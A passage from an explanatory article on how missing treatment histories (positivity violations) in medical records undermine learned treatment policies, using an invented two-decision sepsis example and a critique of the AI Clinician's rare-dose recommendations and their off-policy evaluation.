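# Missing treatment histories in medical records and the reliability of learned treatment policies

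## Learning treatment rules from medical records, and the positivity assumption

A treatment policy is a rule that maps what clinicians have recorded about a patient to a treatment. A simple policy might be to start antiretroviral drugs once an HIV patient's count of CD4 immune cells falls below a certain level, or to change the dose of an anticoagulant whenever the blood clots too fast or too slowly. Care for a long illness usually takes a series of decisions, each based on how the patient responded to the last, and there are far too many possible rules for the whole series to test each one in a trial. Hospitals and disease registries, however, already hold records of which treatments patients received and what happened next, and since the 1980s statisticians have developed methods for comparing policies with such records. They call a policy for several successive decisions a dynamic treatment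 regime. Machine-learning researchers call their work on the same problem offline reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy for repeated decisions using only a fixed set of past records.

Medical records contain the outcome of the treatment each patient received, but not the outcome of the alternative. To estimate how the alternative would have worked, researchers need similar patients who received it, and sometimes there are none. Guidelines and habit lead clinicians to treat certain patients the same way nearly every time, so a method that searches the records for the best policy can recommend a treatment that no such patient received. Positivity is the assumption that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving every treatment under study.

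### A record with two decisions

Suppose an intensive care unit has treated 1,000 patients for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make blood pressure fall dangerously. In the morning, a doctor measures each patient's blood pressure as low or normal ($S_1$) and decides whether to give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure ($A_1$). In the evening, the doctor measures again ($S_2$) and decides again ($A_2$). The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the patient is alive after 30 days and 0 if not. Each patient's record is then the sequence of states, treatments and outcome $(S_1, A_1, S_2, A_2, Y)$. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) presents its own two-decision example in the same form.

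The treatment history at a decision is all the measurements and treatments recorded up to that point. In the morning it is $H_1 = S_1$, and by the evening it is $H_2 = (S_1, A_1, S_2)$. A policy maps the history, or a summary of it, to a treatment or to probabilities of treatments. The two policies compared here are "treat when low", which gives the drug at each decision if the pressure is low then, and "never treat".

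The behaviour policy is the doctors' pattern of treatment in the records. It consists of propensities. A propensity is the probability that a patient with a given history receives a given treatment. In the morning, the doctors in the unit gave the drug to 300 of the 400 patients with low pressure (a propensity of 0.75) and to 60 of the 600 with normal pressure (0.1). The table shows what they did in the evening.

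| Morning pressure | Morning drug | Evening pressure | Patients | No evening drug (survived) | Evening drug (survived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | no | normal | 450 | 400 (380) | 50 (45) |
| normal | no | low | 90 | 20 (16) | 70 (63) |
| low | no | normal | 40 | 30 (27) | 10 (9) |
| low | no | low | 60 | 0 | 60 (42) |
| low | yes | normal | 200 | 100 (85) | 100 (80) |
| low | yes | low | 100 | 20 (10) | 80 (56) |
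| normal | yes | normal | 50 | 40 (36) | 10 (9) |
| normal | yes | low | 10 | 5 (4) | 5 (4) |

Sixty patients had low pressure in the morning, went without the drug, and still had low pressure in the evening. All sixty received the drug that evening, so the cell for patients with this history who did not receive it is empty.

### Three assumptions

Of the 450 patients who never received the drug, 423 (94%) survived. This figure is useless as an estimate of survival under a "never treat" policy, because the doctors mostly withheld the drug from patients who were doing well. Estimating a policy's effect from the records requires three assumptions.

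The consistency assumption fails more often than one might think. It holds if a treated patient's recorded outcome is the one that the same treatment would have produced under the policy. If the records use "vasopressor" for both a small dose and a large one, a policy that prescribes "vasopressor" does not specify a single treatment.

The second assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. A confounder is a patient feature that influences both treatment and outcome. Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice of treatment must be unrelated to how the patient would have fared under any given treatment. Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, describe the typical failure, in which a doctor acts on information the statistician has not measured, such as the patient's colour or a worried remark from a nurse,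 and that information also predicts the outcome. A trial that randomises treatment at each decision satisfies the assumption by design. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2014), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, stress that nobody can verify the assumption from records of ordinary care.

The third assumption is sequential positivity. In its strong form it reads, for every decision $j$, every history $h$ and every treatment $a$ under study:

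$$P(H_j = h) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(A_j = a \mid H_j = h) > 0.$$

Under the strong condition, every treatment must be possible after any history that can occur. Evaluating a single policy requires only the weaker condition in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, which covers the histories that the policy can lead to and the treatments it could then give. In the invented unit, the empty cell violates the strong condition. "Never treat" also violates the weak one because it leads patients into that cell, whereas "treat when low" never does. For a search over many policies, Schulte and colleagues conclude that researchers can only look for the best among the policies whose options occur in the data. If the policies of interest go beyond that, researchers must narrow the set of policies or find another data source.

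Statisticians often add a fourth assumption, that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. All four get too little attention in published work. Of the 79 studies covered by the scoping review *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, 54 neither mentioned positivity nor reported a check for violations. Studies that used reinforcement learning tended to leave the assumptions unmentioned more often than those that used the older statistical methods.

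### The g-formula and its undefined term

Those older methods go back to Robins's *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), which studied copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic. Disabled workers tended to leave their jobs, which ended their exposure. Leaving work was therefore a sign of bad health and a cause of low exposure, and earlier exposure could itself cause workers to leave. Robins's method detected the harm from arsenic, which standard analyses missed whether or not they adjusted for leaving work.

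Evening blood pressure has the same double role in the intensive care unit. It is partly a result of the morning's treatment, so holding it fixed hides some of that treatment's effect, and it is also a reason for the evening's treatment, so ignoring it brings back confounding. The g-formula avoids the dilemma by following the course of events forward in time. For two decisions and a policy $\pi$ it is

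$$E[Y^{\pi}] = \sum_{s_1}\sum_{s_2} P(s_1)\; P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\; E[Y \mid s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2],$$

where $Y^{\pi}$ is the outcome a patient would have under the policy, $a_1$ is the treatment that the policy prescribes for morning state $s_1$, and $a_2$ the one that it prescribes for the history $(s_1, a_1, s_2)$. The first factor is the share of patients who start in each state, the second is how their state develops under the prescribed treatment, and the third is their average outcome.

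The table has every number needed to calculate survival under "treat when low." Half of all patients would have normal pressure both times and stay off the drug (95% survival). A tenth would start with normal pressure, then have low pressure and be treated (90%). The other 40% would start with low pressure and receive the drug at once. Two thirds of them would recover normal pressure and come off it (85%), and the rest would stay on it (70%). The weighted average survival is 88.5%.

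For "never treat" the sum is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.16 \times 0.90 + 0.24 \times E[Y \mid \text{low, no drug, low, no drug}].$$

The first three products add up to 0.699. The last factor is an average over no patients at all, zero divided by zero, and the policy would bring 24% of patients to that point. Their survival could be anything from none to all, so the survival of the whole group could be anything from 69.9% to 93.9%. (The crude 94% lies above even the best case.)

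A prediction rule can fit the records perfectly and still be wrong about a treatment that nobody in them received. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a small example. A first measurement is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a later one equals the first, plus 1 if the patient was treated. No patient in the records was treated. A rule that predicts the first measurement for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones therefore matches every record. If everyone were treated, the later measurement would average 1.5, but the rule would predict 0.

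The search for the best policy runs into the same gap in the data. Most methods work with a Q-function, the expected total future reward of giving a treatment now to a patient with a given history and following a policy afterwards. (Reward is a numerical score of outcomes, here survival.) The calculation starts at the last decision, picks the treatment with the highest Q-value for each history, and then moves back one decision, taking the later choices as settled. For the sixty patients in the fourth row, the Q-value of giving the drug in the evening is 42 out of 60, or 70%. The records provide no data for calculating the Q-value of withholding it, so a method that picks the larger of the two has to get the second value some other way.

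### Why treatments are missing

A structural violation occurs when patients of some kind never receive a treatment. A practical violation occurs when they could receive it but few or none in the sample do. Structural violations are also called deterministic, theoretical or strict, and practical ones random, stochastic or near. According to Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine the effect under a structural violation, whereas under a practical violation the effect has a definite value but the sample contains too little data to estimate it.

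Guidelines are the most common source of structural gaps in well-organised care. The primer *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* explains that, under current stroke guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke generally do not qualify for thrombolysis, which dissolves the clot with a drug. Patients without a blocked large vessel do not qualify for thrombectomy, which removes the clot mechanically. Contraindications also create these gaps. Zivich and colleagues give the example of penicillin for patients allergic to it, but note that the probability of treatment is not quite zero because hospitals make mistakes, though such mistakes may not be worth learning from.

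Some patients in medical records could not have received a treatment because it did not exist yet. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compared two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod, and examined how methodological choices changed the result. Of the choices tested, including patients from the years before fingolimod became available moved the result furthest from the main analysis.

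*POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists physicians' preferences and scarce resources, along with guidelines, as reasons for thin coverage. Preferences and scarce resources can produce either kind of gap. If one doctor dislikes a drug, it will be rare in the records, and if the whole department dislikes it, it will be absent. Small samples also leave gaps by chance. When a few hundred patients are spread over a dozen characteristics, some combinations will lack a treated or an untreated patient.

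The records alone cannot show which kind of gap they contain. Zivich and colleagues print a table of 246 people in which one combination of two characteristics has 15 treated members and no untreated ones, and describe two populations it could have come from. In one, people with that combination cannot go untreated. In the other, 1% of them do, but the sample happened to miss them. Distinguishing the two requires medical knowledge, and the answer determines whether collecting more data is worthwhile. Even when the gap is practical, as in the second population, a larger sample can fill the cells of a table but cannot cover every value of a continuous characteristic such as age or body mass index.

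### What an estimator does with an empty cell

An analyst who feeds incomplete records to standard software will usually get a number. There are two main ways in which software produces one.

The first is weighting. Each patient whose treatments matched the policy gets a weight of one divided by the product of the propensities at each decision, so that the patient also represents similar patients whom the doctors treated differently. For "never treat", a patient with low pressure in the morning, normal pressure in the evening and no drug at either time gets $1/(0.25 \times 0.75)$, about 5.3. Suppose one of the sixty patients in the fourth row had accidentally missed the evening dose. The weight would be $1/(0.25 \times 1/60) = 240$, so this one person would represent almost a quarter of the unit, and the estimate would be 93.9% if that person survived and 69.9% if not. The table contains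 no such person, so the estimator requires dividing by zero, as Zivich and colleagues point out. Software that skips the patients in that row and divides by 1,000 returns 69.9%, which is right if all such patients would have died under the policy. Software that divides by the sum of the weights returns 92%, which is right if they would have fared like the others.

Weighted estimates can become unreliable well before the propensity reaches zero. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, simulated patients over repeated visits and found that even minor near-violations could badly destabilise these estimates. Capping the largest weights, the usual remedy, introduced bias when the cap was tight. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) warn in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* that sparse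 data can increase bias with or without increasing variance, so a narrow confidence interval does not rule out bias.

The second way is to fit a model that extrapolates from other patients. In the invented unit, patients who never received the drug survived in 95% of cases if their pressure was normal throughout, 80% if it was low only in the evening, and 90% if it was low only in the morning. A model that assumes that the effects of the two low readings add up subtracts 15 points and 5 points, and so estimates the missing survival rate at 75%. "Never treat" then comes out at 87.9%, practically level with "treat when low". Because 75% is higher than the 70% survival rate of the sixty patients who received the drug, a policy learned from this model withholds the drug from the patients whom every doctor treated. The doctors may well have treated them all because most people would die of low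 pressure all day without the drug. If only 30% would survive it untreated, the true figure for "never treat" is 77.1%.

Wang and Tom note that a model that extends a pattern can legitimately take the place of positivity. Zivich and colleagues agree, provided that the analyst counts the model's correctness as a further assumption. More flexible methods do not remove this assumption. Zivich and colleagues used a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to estimate propensities from the table of 246 people. The extrapolation depended on a software setting, the minimum number of people in each final branch. With a minimum of ten, the results were close to those of a simple regression, but with a minimum of five, the forest could estimate the propensity of the missing treatment as zero, which brought back the division by zero.

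### Support over many decisions

The support of a dataset of medical records is the set of history and treatment combinations that appear in it often enough to learn from. It shrinks quickly as decisions accumulate. Suppose that at each of 18 decisions, clinicians do what a given rule prescribes with probability 0.9 for patients whose treatment has matched it so far. Then $0.9^{18}$, or 15%, of patients receive treatment that matches the rule throughout. With a probability of 0.8, the share is 1.8%, and with 0.5 it is about 4 in a million.

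Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis and divided their records into four-hour steps, up to 20 per patient. If all of these patients had faced 18 decisions, about 2,900 would have followed the rule throughout at the first probability, about 350 at the second, and most likely none at the third. Survival is recorded only at the end, so a patient whose treatment departs from the rule at one step drops out of a weighted evaluation entirely. Lee et al. (2026) report the same problem in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, where 500 test patients provided as much information as 1.9 equally weighted patients.

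The g-formula multiplies together steps that it can estimate from different patients, so it does not need complete matches, but it does need patients with every history along the way. With two possible states and two treatments, there are 8 possible histories before the second decision. Each further decision multiplies that number by four, which makes about 34 billion before the eighteenth. *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (2025) notes that positivity also gets harder to satisfy with every time point because the number of treatment regimes grows exponentially.

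### Replacing the history by a state

Most of reinforcement learning avoids this explosion with the Markov assumption. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, define it as a "memoryless" property: given the current state and treatment, the next state and reward do not depend on anything earlier. In symbols,

$$P(S_{t+1}, R_t \mid S_1, A_1, \ldots, S_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1}, R_t \mid S_t, A_t),$$

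where $R_t$ is the reward after decision $t$. If current blood pressure really is all that counts, the 34 billion histories collapse into two states, and patients with quite different pasts can stand in for each other.

In the invented unit, this provides an estimate for the empty cell. Across the whole table, 45 patients had low evening pressure and no evening drug, and 30 of them (67%) survived. Of the 215 who had low evening pressure and received the drug, 165 (77%) survived. An analysis that keeps only the current state therefore recommends the drug for the sixty patients, whereas the model in which the two low readings did separate damage recommended against it. Neither recommendation is based on any patients who had low pressure all day without treatment. Where the Markov assumption can be checked, the table is evidence against it. Among patients with low evening pressure and no evening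 drug, 16 of 20 survived if they had been normal and untreated in the morning, compared with 10 of 20 if they had been low and treated.

A state can in principle include more than the latest measurement, up to the patient's full history. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that any shorter summary has to preserve the Markov property and the variables that rule out confounding. Gottesman and colleagues showed that a learned policy can depend heavily on how the state is defined. They learned a sepsis policy using 100 clusters of patients' current measurements as the states, then repeated the procedure, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters agreement fell to 14%.

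Researchers can test the assumption to some extent. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test on eight weeks of hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes. A model that looked four hours back produced the insulin policy with the largest expected return. Six patients is a small sample, but the finding fits what doctors would expect of insulin and meals. Zhang and colleagues think the assumption is often violated in clinical settings, where decisions depend on the patient's whole history.

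### Full and partial coverage

Machine learning researchers discuss positivity in terms of coverage. Full coverage means that the data support every policy under consideration. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, calls this condition strong and difficult to satisfy, and medical records will rarely meet it. Partial coverage means that the data support only some policies, ideally including a good one. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) does not require the data to cover the best possible policy, and the aim is to learn a policy at least as good as any that the data cover. Algorithms that work under partial coverage mostly rely on pessimism, which means scoring each treatment by a low plausible estimate of its value.

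As Rawat points out, coverage and positivity correspond only after the analyst has fixed the policy and the state. With the full history as the state, the thousand records of the invented unit give partial coverage, since they support "treat when low" but not "never treat", which depends on the empty cell. With current blood pressure as the state, the same records give full coverage, since patients with low and with normal pressure both appear with and without the drug at both decisions. Coverage changed because the analyst stopped distinguishing patients whose survival differed by 30 percentage points in the rows where the table allows a comparison.

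## Rarely given sepsis doses recommended by the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, is affected by the same gaps as the invented unit, on a much larger scale. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used past intensive care records to look for better doses of two treatments that raise blood pressure, intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Doctors have little firm guidance on how much of either to give. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and high doses of vasopressors can harm the heart.

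The records came from MIMIC-III, an openly available database of stays at a Boston teaching hospital. The team took 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis and divided each stay into at most 20 four-hour steps, starting about a day before the onset of sepsis. Some 48 variables described the patient at each step, including age, blood pressure, laboratory values and recent treatment. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar records, and each group became one state. The team divided the doses of each of the two treatments into five levels, none and four ranges of increasing size, which makes 25 combinations. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no rewards before the end of the record.

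The next step was to count. If $n(s,a)$ is the number of times that doctors gave dose $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ the number of times that the patient was then in state $s'$ four hours later, the estimated probability of that transition is

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}.$$

From these probabilities the team calculated a Q-value for each dose in each state:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s') + 0.99\,\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

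Here $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving in $s'$, which is zero unless the record ends there, and the factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The policy recommends the dose with the highest Q-value. Neither formula accounts for the size of $n(s,a)$, so a fraction based on $n(s,a) = 6$ counts as much as one based on $n(s,a) = 161$. The only protection against very small samples was a filter that removed any dose doctors had given fewer than five times in a state.

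The 2018 paper estimated that the policy would do better than the doctors, but other researchers soon disputed that estimate, as the next section discusses. The policy's recommendations are easier to examine.

### A patient recovering from heart surgery

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions from the same database. They searched the policy for recommendations that looked too aggressive and gave a clinician the medical notes of patients those recommendations would have affected. In 15 patient states, the policy recommended a dose that doctors had chosen at most 1% of the time in that state.

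One of these states occurred 632 times in the records. Patients in this state had mostly normal measurements, apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. Doctors most often gave them 30 ml of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep an intravenous line open, and no vasopressor. They made this choice 161 times. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid plus a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, a combination doctors had given 6 times.

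The team read the notes of a patient who had come to intensive care after a coronary bypass operation. She needed fluids and vasopressors at first, but 20 hours into her stay the doctors had stopped or nearly stopped both. Imaging had already indicated fluid in her lungs, and the doctors later gave her diuretics to remove some of it. She went home five days after the operation. The policy would have restarted both treatments at substantial doses, which Ji and colleagues think would probably have raised her risk of fluid overload. They found no clear reason in her condition for raising her blood pressure.

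The patient counts help explain why the AI Clinician recommended the rare combination. All 6 patients who received it survived, while 148 of the 161 who received the common combination survived and 13 died. The average reward on the AI Clinician's scale was therefore 100 for the rare combination and 84 for the common one.

### Why the lucky sample wins

Suppose the rare combination was in truth exactly as good as the common one, so that 92% of patients survive either. The probability that six patients in a row survive is then

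$$0.92^6 \approx 0.61,$$

so a perfect record would turn up about 60% of the time without any difference between the treatments. A worse treatment could easily produce one as well. If only 80% of patients survived the rare combination, six out of six would still happen 26% of the time, and if only 61% survived it, 5% of the time.

If the common treatment's true survival rate is 92%, the chance that all 161 of its patients survive is less than one in half a million. The policy picks the treatment with the highest average, which puts treatments with large samples at a disadvantage. Their averages stay close to the true rate, while the averages of small samples vary widely above and below it.

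This problem gets worse as the number of small samples grows. Suppose doctors had tried five rare doses in the same state, each on six patients. If all five were as good as the common dose, the probability that at least one had no deaths would be 99%. If all five were clearly worse, with a true survival rate of 80%, it would still be 78%, so the policy would usually recommend a dose with 20% mortality over one with 8%.

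Statisticians write the general fact as an inequality. If each estimate is right on average, then

$$E\bigl[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\bigr] \;\ge\; \max_a E\bigl[\hat Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

The left side is the average value the calculation assigns to whichever treatment looks best, and the right side is the value of the truly best treatment. They differ whenever chance can change which treatment looks best. The Q-value of a dose includes the maximum over doses at the next step, so an overrated dose in one state makes that state look safer than it is and raises the Q-value of every earlier dose that tends to lead there.

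The AI Clinician's calculation uses the states that patients reached four hours later, rather than using survival rates directly. For the rare combination there are at most six such states, each with a probability of at least one sixth. Ji and colleagues simulated five possible courses for the surgical patient under the policy, and in two of them she left intensive care alive within four hours of restarting the vasopressor. That outcome is possible in the model only if some patient who received the rare dose reached the end of their recorded data at that step. One such patient out of six would give everyone in the state a 17% chance of immediate success.

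Standard checks of uncertainty can miss this. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, learned a similar policy from 21,189 intensive care stays and repeated the calculation on 100 bootstrap samples, datasets drawn at random from the original patients. The value of a dose is uncertain if it varies a lot between samples. This works well for a dose with mixed results, but if all six patients who received a dose survived, their survival rate does not vary between samples. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap cannot reveal coincidences in the original sample. Pessimistic methods such as POLAR address this problem.

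In other uses of reinforcement learning, a policy that overrates a dose will use it, and the disappointing results will then lower the dose's estimated value. Liu and colleagues point out that this correction does not happen with a fixed set of records. The rare dose's estimated value therefore continues to rest on its six survivors.

### Who the six patients were

The six patients may also have differed from the others in the state, in which case their survival would be weak evidence about the dose even if it was not due to chance.

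A cluster built from dozens of measurements is bound to contain patients whom a doctor would tell apart. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually biases learned sepsis policies against treatment, because the sicker patients in a cluster receive more of it and die more often. For the six patients, the bias would have to favor treatment instead. That could happen if, for example, some of them had just had an operation. Surgical patients often need blood pressure support for a few hours and then recover, as the woman with the bypass did, and Ji and colleagues note that the AI Clinician's states may not include surgery as a reason for admission.

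The four-hour steps offer another explanation. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, observe that vasopressors act almost at once. Within a single step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start the drug, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, as if the doctor had treated a patient who did not need it. Such patients would be grouped into a state with mostly normal measurements, which is where the policy made its odd recommendation. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accept that four hours is coarse and describe it as an initial compromise between the data available and the modelling of sudden changes.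 Shorter steps may be better. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, obtained their best and most stable policies with steps of one or two hours, although only under one way of setting up the learning.

Six records are too few to tell whether luck or a difference between patients produced the result, and the remedy depends on which it was. Data from a thousand more patients given the rare dose would greatly reduce the effect of luck. But if doctors kept giving that dose only to patients who were about to recover, the estimate would converge on the wrong value.

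### The hundred states with the rarest recommendations

A single odd recommendation is weak evidence about a policy that covers 750 states, so Ji and colleagues collected the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely given the recommended dose. In these states, doctors gave the recommended dose 1.5% of the time on average (6.4 cases per state) and their most common dose 35.7% of the time (154.5 cases per state). The 100 states account for 26.2% of all steps in the training data, so patients pass through them often.

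The doctors' most common choice included no vasopressors in 99 of these 100 states, but the policy recommended them in 87. In 49 states it recommended a large dose, meaning one in the upper half of the non-zero doses.

The low counts are expected because the team selected states with rare recommendations. The 87 states where the policy recommended a vasopressor are more informative. Since 20 of the 25 combinations include a vasopressor, choosing at random would produce a vasopressor recommendation in about 80 of 100 states, and a large dose in about 40. The policy's figures are close to these, as one would expect if much of its choice were due to chance. The comparison is rough, since the filter had already removed some of the 25 combinations in each state. Ji and colleagues say only that the high doses "may be linked" to small samples. They did not test this directly by relearning the policy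 without the rare doses.

Komorowski and colleagues saw the AI Clinician's filter as a safety feature. In their 2019 reply, they report that more than 5% of doctors' choices matched the policy's recommendation in 513 of the 750 states, and they conclude that the policy does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never made. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or less of the choices matched. The filter's minimum of five cases is also a weak requirement in states with many visits. In a state with 632 visits, a dose passes if doctors gave it 0.8% of the time.

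They also defend the vasopressors on medical grounds, arguing that doctors are not a gold standard and that an algorithm may point to new or infrequent treatments. They cite a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment brought shock under control more often than standard care. This is a fair reason to take an unusual recommendation seriously and test it in a trial. It is weak support for this one, because a trial in patients with shock has little bearing on a woman with stable blood pressure who was getting better. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the assurance that rare decisions are not available to the policy.

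### Faults that larger samples would not cure

Two of the other problems that Ji and colleagues found come from the way the AI Clinician's code prepares the records, so they would remain even if thousands of patients had received each dose.

One problem is that the data include at most 20 steps per patient, and many patients were still in intensive care when the recording window closed. The code gave each of them an artificial last transition, to survival or to death, depending on whether they were alive after 90 days. Because a state contains no information about how long the patient has been in intensive care, the model cannot tell that these endings all occurred at step 20. It spreads them over the earlier steps and so overestimates the chance that a stay ends at any given step. In the processed data, a critically ill patient who was receiving heavy treatment at step 20 and was alive after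 90 days looks like someone who went home during heavy treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues checked their model by simulating 2.5 million stays under the doctors' own policy. The average simulated stay lasted 14.51 steps, against 14.42 in the data, and mortality was also nearly identical. But when Ji and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation, they found that the number of stays fell steadily with length, whereas the real lengths had a bell-shaped distribution.

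The other fault concerns patients who leave intensive care while still on vasopressors. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them for a while before discharge. Of the 8,271 stays in the training data that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% had a vasopressor in the last step. Of the simulated stays under the learned policy that ended the same way, 52.8% did, and 31.2% had a large dose. Such cases probably appear in the training data because the records are divided into four-hour steps. Each step keeps only the highest dose, so a patient who received the drug briefly at the start of the last step counts as having left on it. The limit of 20 steps adds more cases. Of the 1,714 survivors whose records were cut off at the limit, 10.3% were on vasopressors at that point.

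Neither explanation accounts for the jump from about 5% or 10% to more than half. The maximisation is again needed to explain it. It selects doses that appear to lead quickly to the survival state, and a few misleading discharges on vasopressors make vasopressor doses appear to do so. Here the flaw in the data could persist in a sample of any size, and the maximisation would still favour those doses.

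Missing information caused another error. The second patient whose notes the team read had collapsed because of a large lung tumour and died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulated courses, he received restrained doses of fluids and vasopressors and survived for 90 days. No dose of either could have treated the tumour. Ji and colleagues suggest adding the tumour to the variables that define a state.

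### Raising the minimum count

The obvious way to guard against lucky results from small samples is to require larger ones. The table shows how much this helps in the state with 632 visits. It gives the probability that a rare dose's observed survival rate exceeds the common dose's 92%, for different true survival rates of the rare dose.

| Patients given the rare dose | Survivors needed to beat 92% | True survival 92% | True survival 80% | True survival 70% |
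|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 60% | 26% | 12% |
| 21 | 20 | 49% | 6% | 0.6% |

With 21 patients, a dose that is as good as the common one still ranks above it about half the time, which does no harm. Much worse doses now rarely rank above it.

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, tried a higher minimum on the real records. They built a simulated sepsis unit from MIMIC-III to test learning algorithms, largely following the AI Clinician's design. The main differences are that later rewards count in full and that a dose is available in a state only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. For comparison, they also built a version with the old minimum of five. In the hospital data, 77% of patients survived. The best possible policy saved 96% of simulated patients with the old minimum, which Choudhary and colleagues call unreasonably high, and 88% with the new one. Survival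 under the doctors' own policy was practically the same in both versions, at 77% and 78%, so the best policy's extra eight points with the old minimum came from choosing among the rare doses.

The researchers suspect that the best policy exploited rare doses that had done well by chance. As a further check, they randomly removed available doses 32 times and measured how the policies performed. Results varied more in the version with the old minimum, as would be expected if a policy depends on a few such doses.

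The length of the stays also suggests this. Under the best policy with the old minimum, a simulated patient stayed for 24.8 steps on average, almost twice the 13.3 steps in the data. With 23% mortality spread over 13.3 steps, fewer than 2% of single steps end in death. If doctors gave a dose six times in a state, there is about a 90% chance that none of those steps ended in death, in which case the model sets the risk of dying at that step to zero. By moving from one such dose to the next, a policy could presumably keep a simulated patient alive until a discharge came along, and since later rewards count in full, waiting does not reduce the total reward. Even among doses given 21 times, about 70% would show no death at that step. The higher minimum reduces the problem but does not remove it, and part of the remaining gap between 88% and 77% may still be luck. Choudhary and colleagues warn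 against drawing any medical conclusions from the environment.

A higher minimum also removes much ordinary care. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) reports that 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and dose in the current version of ICU-Sepsis meet the minimum, about three doses per state. For the other 15,587, the environment uses the average of the doses that do meet it. If simulated doctors choose doses as often as the real ones did, 48% of stays include at least one dose that does not meet the minimum.

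Some of those excluded doses are not unusual, because the minimum count ignores how often each state occurred. If doctors saw a state 30 times and gave a particular dose 15 times, a rule requiring more than 20 uses excludes that dose, even though they chose it half the time. In the state with 632 visits, a dose they chose 21 times, or 3.3% of the time, is kept.

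## Judging learned sepsis policies on records that seldom match them

The AI Clinician's developers could not try it on patients. Their estimate that it would do better than doctors came from old records in which doctors had made every decision. This is off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from records produced under a different one. The main methods differ in how they handle patients whose treatment differed from the policy's recommendation. Importance weighting drops those patients and makes the remaining ones count for more. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps everyone and uses a model to predict how patients would have fared under the policy's treatments.

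### Importance weights

Importance weighting multiplies one ratio for each decision in a patient's record:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}.$$

$a_{i,t}$ is the treatment that patient $i$ received at step $t$, $s_{i,t}$ is the patient's state and $T_i$ is the number of decisions. The numerator of each fraction is the probability that the policy under evaluation would have given that treatment. The denominator is the doctors' propensity, which researchers must estimate from the same records. If a policy always gives one treatment in a given state, a single disagreement with the recorded treatments during the stay makes the weight zero, and complete agreement gives the weight already used for the invented unit.

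If $G_i$ is the patient's total reward and $n$ the number of patients, there are two common ways to average:

$$\hat V_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i G_i, \qquad \hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Ordinary importance sampling is right on average if the propensities are right and positivity holds, but a few very large weights can make an estimate very inaccurate. Weighted importance sampling always gives an estimate within the range of the outcomes in the data, but it has some bias. If only one patient matches the policy, the weight cancels, and the weighted estimate is that patient's outcome.

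These two methods gave survival estimates of 69.9% and 92% for "never treat" in the invented intensive care unit. Of the thousand patients there, 86.6% survived under their doctors, and "treat when low" would have saved 88.5%. Weighted importance sampling, which gave the 92% estimate, therefore ranks "never treat" above both, although that policy could well be worse than either.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

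Fitted Q-evaluation learns the Q-function of the policy under evaluation. The update rule, as *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) states it, is

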